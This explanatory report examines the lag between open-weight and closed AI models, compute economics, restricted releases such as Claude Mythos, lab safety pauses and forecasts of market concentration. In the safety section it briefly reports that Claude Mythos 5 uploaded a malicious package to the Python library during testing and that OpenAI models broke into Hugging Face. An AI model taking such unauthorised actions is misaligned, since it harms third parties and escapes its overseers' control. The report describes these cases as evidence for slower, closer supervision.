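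Longer estimates of the lag mostly come from tests whose questions developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated the lag across 17 benchmarks at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which included unpublished tests, put the model about eight months behind the frontier. Makers of open-weight models seem to gain more than the leaders do from training on public questions. Private tests are a better guide to how a model will handle a company's own unfamiliar work.

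How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Even for a single model, the estimated gap between open-weight and closed models can depend on the choice of tests. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024, 71 days behind the closed frontier, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis compared each model with the best result of its era on the tests that mattered at the time. By that standard, no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o.

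Mozilla used the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The best closed model managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight one, and the length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so

lag = log₂(1.74) × 5.5 = 4.4 months.

Mozilla also found that the length for open-weight models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch AI's finding that the gap is widening gives little support to that extrapolation.

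Open-weight models can also be much less capable than closed ones even when the lag is short. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found in June that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, so anyone whose task needed that score had no open-weight option. All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but Raschka points out that developers may have had the same ability in private for some time.

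### At home, on a rented server or through a host

Models that fit on a home computer are further behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best model a consumer graphics card could run matched the frontier of up to a year earlier. Memory is the main obstacle, because a chip works quickly only with parameters it holds in its own memory:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

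Hosts and hobbyists often store each parameter in four bits, which slightly reduces accuracy. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz (2026), so it takes up 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each. A 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which Willison was running on a laptop in November 2026, takes up 13.5 gigabytes.

The table compares costs for someone who sends 100 requests a day, or 10.5 million tokens a month. Each request is 3,500 tokens, the average length OpenRouter found for people. The table assumes home graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory at $2,000 each, and H100 chips with 80 gigabytes at October's rent of $2.74 an hour. For the host's price, it uses Menlo's average of 13 cents per million tokens for the small model and a guess of $1 per million for the large one.

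| | Qwen 3.8 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the parameters | 13.5 GB | 1,400 GB |
| At home | 1 card, $2,000 | 44 cards, $88,000 |
| On rented chips | 1 chip, $2,000 a month | 24 chips, $48,000 a month |
| Through a host | $1.37 a month | $10.50 a month |

Eighteen H100s could just hold Kimi K3, but H100s usually come in servers of eight, and users' conversations need memory too. The 44 home cards would have almost no memory to spare and could draw 25 kilowatts, which would cost over $4 an hour at average American prices. Hobbyists can instead keep a large model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but makes every answer much slower.

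Hosts are so much cheaper because thousands of people share their chips. At $1 per million tokens, renting the 24 chips breaks even only at 48 billion tokens a month, or about 4,600 people each sending 100 requests a day, if the chips can handle that many. At home, the single $2,000 card would take more than a century to pay for itself at $1.37 a month, before counting electricity. For someone who runs agents all day, it would take about five years, since a hundred agent requests a day, at OpenRouter's average of 86,200 tokens each, would cost about $34 a month through a host.

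People who run models themselves therefore mostly do so for reasons other than saving money. A hospital may not be allowed to send records to another company, and a ship at sea may have no connection. Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they start running models themselves, and these costs suggest the same. Most companies that adopt open-weight models will depend on a host instead of a developer, and a host is easier to replace.

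### The few companies that publish

Many companies host open-weight models, but the models come from a few publishers. According to 岳, Menlo's survey found that American companies spent 61 per cent of their open-weight model spending on Moonshot's Kimi, 15 per cent on DeepSeek, 11 per cent on Z.ai's GLM, 7 per cent on Meta's Llama and 3 per cent on Alibaba's Qwen. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,100, more than twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

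Chinese models account for 89 per cent of American companies' spending on open-source models. The headline of 财联社's article says that the money flows to Chinese companies, but the survey classifies spending by model. When an American company pays the American host Fireworks to run the Chinese model Kimi, most or all of the payment may stay in the United States. However, American users depend more each month on the supply of new Chinese models. By 1 November, Chinese models had processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter for 27 weeks in a row, 吕 (2026) reports in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国*.

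Publishers also decide what a model can do before they release it. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Users can train a model further, but only a few have the money and skill to restore what its publisher removed.

Companies that publish their models' weights can also stop doing so. Bloomberg reported that in mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, without releasing the weights. Epoch AI's table shows that Alibaba had already sold Qwen3-Max only through its own service in September 2025, while continuing to publish smaller models. Meta, once the leading American publisher of weights, offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without them. However, Mozilla notes that a large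 American developer returned to publishing weights in the summer of 2026.

Governments can also restrict open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app, exempts technology that is already public, and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. Weights already on people's computers would be unaffected. But a new model is not public until it is released, so its maker might need a licence, which officials could delay or refuse. Mozilla reports that the American government considered banning open-weight models and decided against it.

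Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of what users would lose if Chinese companies stopped publishing open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and matched the best closed models of 175 days earlier. On 3 December it was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users could keep their existing Kimi model, and American publishers would reach its level in about three months if they continued at the same pace. After that, open-weight models would be roughly six months behind the best closed models instead of three. This assumes that American publishers can progress without Chinese models to learn from, and that Amazon keeps publishing.

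Sales of open-weight models give neither Chinese nor American companies much reason to keep publishing them. At 13 cents per million tokens, Menlo's 2,900 trillion tokens a month are worth about $380 million, or $4.5 billion a year, and hosts take a large part of that. Anthropic, by comparison, took in $17 billion in a single quarter. Publishers need some other return. Alibaba and Amazon can gain customers for their cloud services, and a start-up like Moonshot can attract attention that leads to investment. Companies could therefore stop giving models away for reasons that have little to do with how many people use them.

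## Why leaders can stay ahead while everyone catches up

If publishers stopped releasing open-weight models, anyone who wanted a new one would have to train it. Training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year. That helps small developers, but also the companies with the largest budgets.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance, p, as

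p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where i is the money spent on training, fₕ converts money into computing, and fₐ converts computing into performance. Cheaper chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ. As they improve, a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test. In 2021 it cost $5.

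Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls threefold a year. It comes within a $10 million budget once the cost has fallen 100-fold, which takes

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 = 4.2 years.

| | Today | In 2 years | In 4.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the capability | $1 billion | $111 million | $10 million |
| Training that $10 million buys, at today's costs | $10 million | $90 million | $1 billion |
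| Training that $1 billion buys, at today's costs | $1 billion | $9 billion | $100 billion |

By the time the smaller developer has the capability, the leader can train a model that would cost $100 billion today. The leader also reaches new capabilities first.

Pilz and colleagues start from three simplifying assumptions and then relax them. The first is that budgets stay constant, but the leaders' spending has grown quickly. If it keeps growing 3.09-fold a year, the rate Korinek and Vipra cite, a capability the leader reaches two years from now will come within the $10 million budget six years later.

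The second assumption is that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms. Leading developers now publish little about their methods, and some design their own chips, so their costs probably fall faster than everyone else's.

The third is that people can use only the models they train themselves, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no training budget and gets abilities that are months old, whereas the calculation above implies a wait of years.

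Pilz and colleagues also expect the leader's advantage to shrink where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so even a much larger budget can improve them only slightly.

### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that something similar happens even without a ceiling on any particular task, because each extra unit of computing improves a model less than the one before. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that spent $1,000 in 2017 and has raised its budget about 3.6-fold every year since. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective.

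They measure the result by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Earlier research on training gives the formula

loss = 1070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

where C is the amount of effective computing, and 1.7 is the minimum, because no model can predict text perfectly. The table applies their figures.

| Year | Leader's spending | Small developer's loss above the minimum | Leader's loss above the minimum | Difference | Ratio |
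|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | $45,500 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 2027 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 2032 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, although the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much by 2027. With an older estimate of how loss falls with computing, the peak comes after about ten years. The leader's spending could not keep growing this way for long, since by 2037 it would be about as large as the world economy. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the difference changes little if investment stops growing after five years.

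They expect people who only run models to catch up even sooner than those who train them. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, a user with a fixed budget can run one ten times larger, which normally takes 100 times as much computing to train. To estimate how fast this happens, they used Epoch AI's figure of a ninefold yearly fall in prices. Epoch AI no longer trusts that figure, but its newer one of 13-fold would support the same conclusion.

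Their evidence is weaker than their theory. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the best models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models at any price. When they compared models by size instead, the gap was constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. Scores on such a test also have to converge eventually, because no model can score more than 100 per cent.

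The theory is most reliable for models that learn by imitating human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it applies to models that learn from their own practice, which can acquire skills that no text contains. Goldstein and Salib credit this kind of training with most of the progress since late 2024, so this uncertainty may now affect much of what leading developers do.

### Two readings of the same gap

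A year later all three, with two new co-authors, qualified that conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that whether modest models catch up with the best depends on the measure of ability.

Suppose a task has many steps and a model has to get every one right. If it makes an error on a share ε of steps, the longest task it completes half the time has about

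n = 0.69 ÷ ε

steps. A model with a 1 per cent error rate manages 69 steps, and one with a 0.1 per cent error rate manages 690. The difference between their error rates is under one percentage point, but one can do a job ten times as long. Error rates fall roughly in line with loss, so the last column of the table above gives a rough idea of how much longer the leader's tasks could be. By 2032 the small developer would be only 0.03 behind in loss, but the leader's model would handle tasks some 19 times as long.

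Fogelson and colleagues prove that leaders and followers must converge in the long run on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score or a success rate. On a measure without a limit, they generally converge only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing, which rises only from 1.30 to 1.60 (in base 10) as computing goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations. Task length grows far faster than this, so a leader that keeps increasing its spending faster than others keeps its advantage.

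They illustrate the choice with two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants the work done between checks to be correct. Once cheap models are nearly always right over a few hours, this engineer has little reason to pay for a better one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, so a larger model is always worth something to them.

Pilz and colleagues are right that the leader stays ahead, but a lead in task length is expensive to maintain. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computing, so the developers with $1 billion and $10 million budgets in the first example would differ only about twofold in the length of task their models could complete.

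The most useful data would track task length for modest and leading models over several years, on tests that developers have not seen. In Mozilla's figures, the best closed model handled tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models did, but the open-weight models were improving faster. These figures do not show the gap growing, though they cover a short period. Fogelson and colleagues also want to know how a developer's revenue rises with its spending on computing. If customers stop paying extra for better models, the leaders will not be able to keep outspending everyone else, and the gap in computing will shrink. Anthropic received roughly half of the spending on OpenRouter for about 12 per cent of the tokens, which suggests that many customers still pay extra for the best models. Both theories depend on the leading developers' secret methods spreading, but nobody outside those companies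 can yet measure how much of their progress comes from such methods.

### When being behind matters

A model that was good enough for a fixed task last year is still good enough now. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled device that has to recognise a short list of commands. A better model would understand rarer words, but the device would not work any better.

In competition, however, the standard is whatever the opponent can do. Suppose a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, a formula that underlies chess ratings. The table compares two AI models with each other and with a human opponent whose strength stays at 10.

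| | Now | After both models triple in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the leading model | 200 | 600 |
| Strength of the following model | 100 | 300 |
| Leading model beats the human | 95% | 98% |
| Following model beats the human | 91% | 97% |
| Leading model beats the following one | 67% | 67% |

The gap between the two models when each competes against the human shrinks from about four percentage points to under two, but the gap when they compete against each other doesn't change. Chess has followed the same pattern. Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, but a stronger engine still beats a weaker one.

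According to Pilz and colleagues, success in trading, lawsuits and the competition for people's attention depends on performing better than rivals. A trader who is slightly faster than everyone else can take nearly all of the profit from a small pricing error. If everyone's AI improves at the same rate, their relative positions stay the same, and whoever has the best model keeps winning more often.

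Research is partly a contest. The first company to find a drug gets the patent, but patients everywhere can benefit, and a second laboratory can build on the discovery. AI research is closer to a pure contest if Cotra is right that a small lead would grow once AI does most of the research. Anthropic made a similar point in a June 2026 blog post about pausing AI development, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

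Cybersecurity is partly a contest and partly a fixed task. A company that keeps its software up to date is in a contest, since attackers need a flaw that its defenders have not yet found. But attackers can use last year's model to break into a company that has not installed last year's fixes. Fraud is also closer to a fixed task, because people do not get much better at spotting a fake voice each year.

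Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated how much computing such crimes would need. He found, from more than 5,000 open-weight models, that the model size needed for a modest average score on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then simulated the computing needed to repeat real campaigns of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and fake images with small models. Nearly all would run on ordinary consumer hardware, and ten old data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would be enough for any of them. Puri did not test whether models that small would fool enough people, and he notes that developers may have tuned some models to score well on the tests. But the access effect makes it likely that models of this size will soon be good enough, if they are not already.

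### One model, two sets of rules

A developer with a lead can also decide who gets to use its models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited an early version of its Mythos model to about 150 organisations because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

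Fable is the public version and Mythos the restricted version of the same underlying model. In the first pair, released on 9 June, Fable 5 passed some questions about subjects such as cybersecurity to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and some of these questions were harmless. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards removed, to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies through Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government.

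The latest pair came out on 9 November.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The same | The same |
| Price per million input and output tokens | $8 and $40 | $8 and $40 |
| Who can use it | All users | Approved organisations |
| Cybersecurity and biology safeguards | Strong | Lifted for approved work |

Organisations that want Mythos apply through one of two verification programmes, for security or the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A small security firm that Anthropic turns down cannot get Mythos by paying more, and a further fall in inference costs would not help it.

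The safeguards also affect people who have no interest in hacking. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, notes that in Anthropic's own results for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed computer commands. It attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic has tried to reduce such mistakes, and its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* mentions a change to the biology safeguards that greatly reduced false alarms.

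Governments can also restrict a model. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that US government directives took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off sale soon after their release. Every customer lost access at once, though Fable 5 returned in July.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The widest gap is between a developer's own staff and everyone else, because staff use a model before anyone can buy it. Anthropic says its latest model, before release, helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. If a developer uses a model privately for four months, and open-weight models match it three months after it goes on sale, people who rely on open-weight models are seven months behind the developer. Counting from the release date would give a lag of only three months.

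On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures that affect this gap. The company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Existing models stay on sale. On its own, such a pause widens the gap, since staff can keep using models that customers cannot buy.

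Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects such as alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. The delay narrows Anthropic's lead if its rivals keep going. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months, and six weeks is about a third of that gap.

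The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. This wait is relevant to Cotra's fear that a leader could use its best AI to pull further ahead in private, but two weeks is short compared with the months a model may spend in the laboratory.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's share price rose on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost the company much, although a share price can move for many reasons in one day.

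### Safety and the concentration of power

The safety case for these limits starts from the access effect. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders to encounter dangerous abilities first and others to acquire them later, so the time in between is the best chance to prepare. During that time, a developer can give defenders the stronger model while attackers have only the weaker one. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so defenders would have about that long to find and fix flaws. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where even a better model might not quickly find a cure for a poison that a weaker one helped to design.

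In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The harms he lists include cyberattacks, bioterrorism and people losing control of AI systems. Some of the evidence comes from models under test. Gangwar reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python code that programmers download from. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both incidents happened before the models reached the public, so restricting release would not have prevented them. They better support slower training and closer supervision inside the laboratories.

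Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for the government to have unsafe frontier models "blocked or reversed". Only blocking would work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

The objection is that these limits give more power to a few developers and the governments that work with them. Anthropic chooses which organisations may use Mythos, and some of those it turns down may compete with those it approves. Gundlach and colleagues see the same period as useful for designing safeguards, but call it a "double-edged sword" because small groups can gather power and influence while it lasts. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), an academic research group, questions one of the dangers used to justify the limits. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research disputing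 the claim that self-improving AI would become all-powerful. If IGP is right, there is less reason to accept the control these limits create.

The objection is stronger against secrecy than against a delay with a stated purpose. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, which would shrink the private lead but also put a dangerous model on the market sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would place outside evaluators in the laboratories with access like an employee's, and says that Anthropic has already begun working with some. Evaluators would let outsiders know what a company has without letting attackers use it, but they would not help a small firm that needs the stronger model to compete.

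Restrictions also lose their safety purpose over time. Once anyone can download an open-weight model that is as good at hacking as Mythos, keeping Mythos from ordinary customers protects very few people. Anthropic could identify that point for each model by comparing its own test results with those of open-weight models. Lifting the limits at about that time would make the safety explanation more convincing, while keeping them much longer would mainly determine which of its customers have the better tool.

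## Forecasting AI's outcome from these cases

Reference-class forecasting predicts an outcome from the outcomes of similar cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in the 1970s because people who plan a project from its own details tend to be too optimistic. The forecaster chooses a set of comparable cases, counts how often each outcome occurred, and then adjusts for what is unusual about the new case. If a family expects a new kitchen to take six weeks, but twenty neighbours' kitchens took ten weeks on average, ten is a better starting estimate. The family might then lower it to nine because the cabinets have already arrived.

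### Six technologies and AI so far

The cases comparable to AI are technologies that became much cheaper. The measures differ from row to row because nobody has recorded the same ones for every technology.

| | Price fall per year | Rebound | Spread of use | Suppliers | Could users own the means of production? | Legal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (US) | 5%, 1902–1970 | Spending on light per person doubled in Britain, 1800–2000 | 11% of farms in 1935, over 98% by the early 1980s | One in a typical town | Rarely, though farm cooperatives owned lines | State price control, the 1935 Act, farm loans |
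| Mainframes | About 35% for all computing, 1940–2001 | Computers rose from 0.25% to 1% of the US economy, 1970–2000 | Mostly large organisations | One with 74% of the market in 1967 | Yes, but their programs tied them to the maker | 13-year case against IBM, dropped |
| Personal computers | About 44%, 1980s and 1990s | As for mainframes | 8% of US homes in 1984, 51% in 2000 | Dozens of makers, one main operating system | Yes | Case against Microsoft |
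| Cloud | Slower since the mid-2010s | No comparable figure | Most internet users, through apps | Three with 62% of spending | Yes, at a higher cost for small or uneven needs | British inquiry, EU ban on switching fees |
| Bandwidth | 36%, 1998–2015 | Traffic doubled yearly in the late 1990s | 16% to over 70% of the world online in two decades | Many carriers, but few lines into each home | Only the largest buyers | AT&T break-up in telephones |
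| Solar panels | 19%, 2010–2024 | Pakistan imported 17 gigawatts in 2024 | Households and firms that can afford them | Many makers, mostly in China | Yes | Little in Pakistan |
| AI so far | 92% at fixed performance, 40% or less for a broad index | Paid tokens up 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold on OpenRouter in 2026 | 18.8% of working-age people | About a dozen leading developers, one main chip designer | Open-weight models yes, chips rarely | No main partnership blocked, two models briefly off sale |

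Use grew in all six earlier cases as the price fell, though growth came later where something besides price held it back, as on American farms. In five of the six, a few firms controlled something customers could not easily avoid: the local wires, IBM's machines, Microsoft's operating system, the big cloud platforms and the line into the home. Solar panels are the exception, since many companies make them, though most are in one country.

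How fast prices fell does not distinguish the concentrated cases from the others. Mainframes and bandwidth got cheaper at almost the same rate, but one company dominated mainframes while many carriers sold bandwidth. Whether users own the equipment seems to matter more. People who owned a computer or a solar panel could usually keep using it whatever its maker did next, and even Microsoft's power over computer owners was narrower than a cloud company's power over its customers.

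Laws changed who owned an industry more often than they changed how fast its prices fell. The price of household electricity fell by about the same proportion before and after Congress broke up the holding companies. Cheap loans for power lines to farms did more to expand access than any of the competition cases.

Laplace's rule of succession turns such a count into a probability. If an outcome occurred in s of n cases, the chance that it occurs in the next one is

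(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

A few firms held some essential layer in five of the six cases. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a 75 per cent chance, (5 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), that a few firms will hold some essential layer of AI.

### How fragile the count is

The forecast depends on the layer. A few firms sold the product that was itself getting cheaper in only three of the six cases (electricity, mainframes and cloud), so the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of that outcome. This count is the better guide to AI models, while a count of cases where a few firms controlled any essential layer is the better guide to chips and data centres.

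The forecast also depends on the date chosen for each case. In 1967, one company dominated the computer industry. By 1987, dozens of companies made personal computers, and by 1999 nearly all of their machines ran Microsoft's operating system. Long-distance telephone service went from one dominant company to several and then back towards a few.

Six cases is also a very small sample. Even if the true rate of concentration were only 42 per cent, five or more of six cases would show it about one time in twenty. Mainframes, personal computers, cloud and bandwidth are also closely related parts of one industry and share some of the same companies. If they count as a single case, two of three cases show concentration, and the rule gives 60 per cent.

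Courts and historians also skew the sample by paying most attention to industries that somebody dominated. Suppose 100 technologies became cheap and a few firms ended up controlling 30 of them. If historians wrote about 20 of those 30 but only 7 of the other 70, their readers would see concentration in 20 of 27 cases, or 74 per cent.

At a fixed level of performance, AI's price is falling far faster than any of the others did, though the broad index in the table has fallen no faster than the price of personal computers did. The American government's case against IBM lasted 13 years. At 35 per cent a year, the price of computing fell about 270-fold in that time. At 13-fold a year, the price of AI at a fixed level of performance would fall as far in just over two years. If a case against an AI company took as long as IBM's, the court would rule on a market that had already changed greatly.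 Rapid change could help newcomers get around a dominant firm, as makers of small computers did with IBM, but it could equally help a leader that moves faster than the rules can adapt.

Two other features of AI have a clearer effect on the estimate. Spending on training leading models has roughly tripled each year, which favours concentration among developers. Open-weight models favour dispersion, since people can download a model that is only three months old, which was never possible with a power station. There is no good evidence on the size of either adjustment, so the method can't give an estimate much more precise than 50 to 75 per cent.

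### What earlier forecasters got wrong

Forecasters got prices wrong less often than the fame of "too cheap to meter" suggests. Lewis Strauss, who overlooked the fixed costs in an electricity bill, got them wrong, as did France's reactor planners. But Greenberger and Drucker were right that computing would become cheap, and Gilder and Cairncross were right about bandwidth.

More of them got the timing wrong. Irwin and Drucker expected most companies to rent their computing within ten or twenty years, but it took about forty. The companies that laid optical fibre in the 1990s expected traffic to grow much sooner than it did, and two of the largest went bankrupt.

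Ownership was the hardest part to predict, and even someone who forecast the price correctly could be wrong about who would end up in control. Forecasters tended to assume that whoever supplied the technology would also control its use, and most experts on computer utilities did not foresee that customers would buy their own small computers. Forecasters of cheap bandwidth said much less about who would profit from it, and the main winners were companies with large audiences.

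### How AI forecasts have done

Recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and their error was small. Developments they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen.

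| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario: revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
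| Todd: revenue rate of the leading developers, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Probably lower |

Only Todd's own revenue forecast may prove too high. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The least accurate forecast was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems.

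Part of Todd's explanation also applies to prices. On a trend that grows by a constant ratio, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, but forecasters tend to think in percentage points. A price drop from 40 cents to 3 cents is likewise as large a proportional fall as one from $5.20 to 40 cents, although the saving looks trivial.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and some were his own, but other evidence supports him. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it almost as soon as the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the new model had added two to the three that earlier models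 had solved between them.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described much faster AI progress than most experts expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75 per cent in July. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent. The scenario was too fast overall, but its revenue forecast was too low.

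None of this reveals much about who will control AI. If new abilities arrive earlier than expected, cheap versions probably will too, but so will any advantage they give the first company to have them.

### What forecasters expect of AI's market

Most of the published forecasts about control concern open-weight models. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), posted on the forecasting platform Metaculus in October 2023, covered 1 January of several years. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and the platform annulled the question for 2026. In January 2025, open-weight models were still months behind. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1, released that month, trailed the closed frontier by 130 days, so a model could evidently count as "frontier" without matching the best.

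In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on a popular index of model ability and found that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December. On that day the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 337 to 368 on a related index, according to Raschka. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not trust this extrapolation. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months. It had shrunk from 15 months to one or two in coding but had grown moderately on most other tests.

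FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model*, a forecast from mid-2026, gives a 13 per cent chance that an open-weight model will lead a major general leaderboard "for at least 25% of days in calendar year 2027". It gives a 35 to 45 per cent chance that one will reach first place at all. Together, these estimates imply that a model that reached first place would have about a one-in-three chance of staying there for the required 91 days, as the median lead on such rankings lasts only about seven weeks.

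FutureSearch makes its forecasts with AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, so FutureSearch's 13 per cent is a serious estimate. But first place is a demanding test, because most people would gain nearly as much from a cheap model that was always in third place.

Unlike the optimists about open models, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted "far more divergence ahead" between leading laboratories' models and open ones, as the laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI*, a forum post that quotes the passage, replied that the gap was closing and stood at about a year. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a June 2026 post written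 with help from AI, graded the forecast as wrong because the gap had narrowed to three to six months. It would change the grade to undecided if the gap passed about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. A reader objected that investors plainly believe closed models have a lasting advantage. The narrower gap in ability supports the grade, but open-weight models received about 4 per cent of American companies' spending in Menlo Ventures' survey, which supports the reader's objection.

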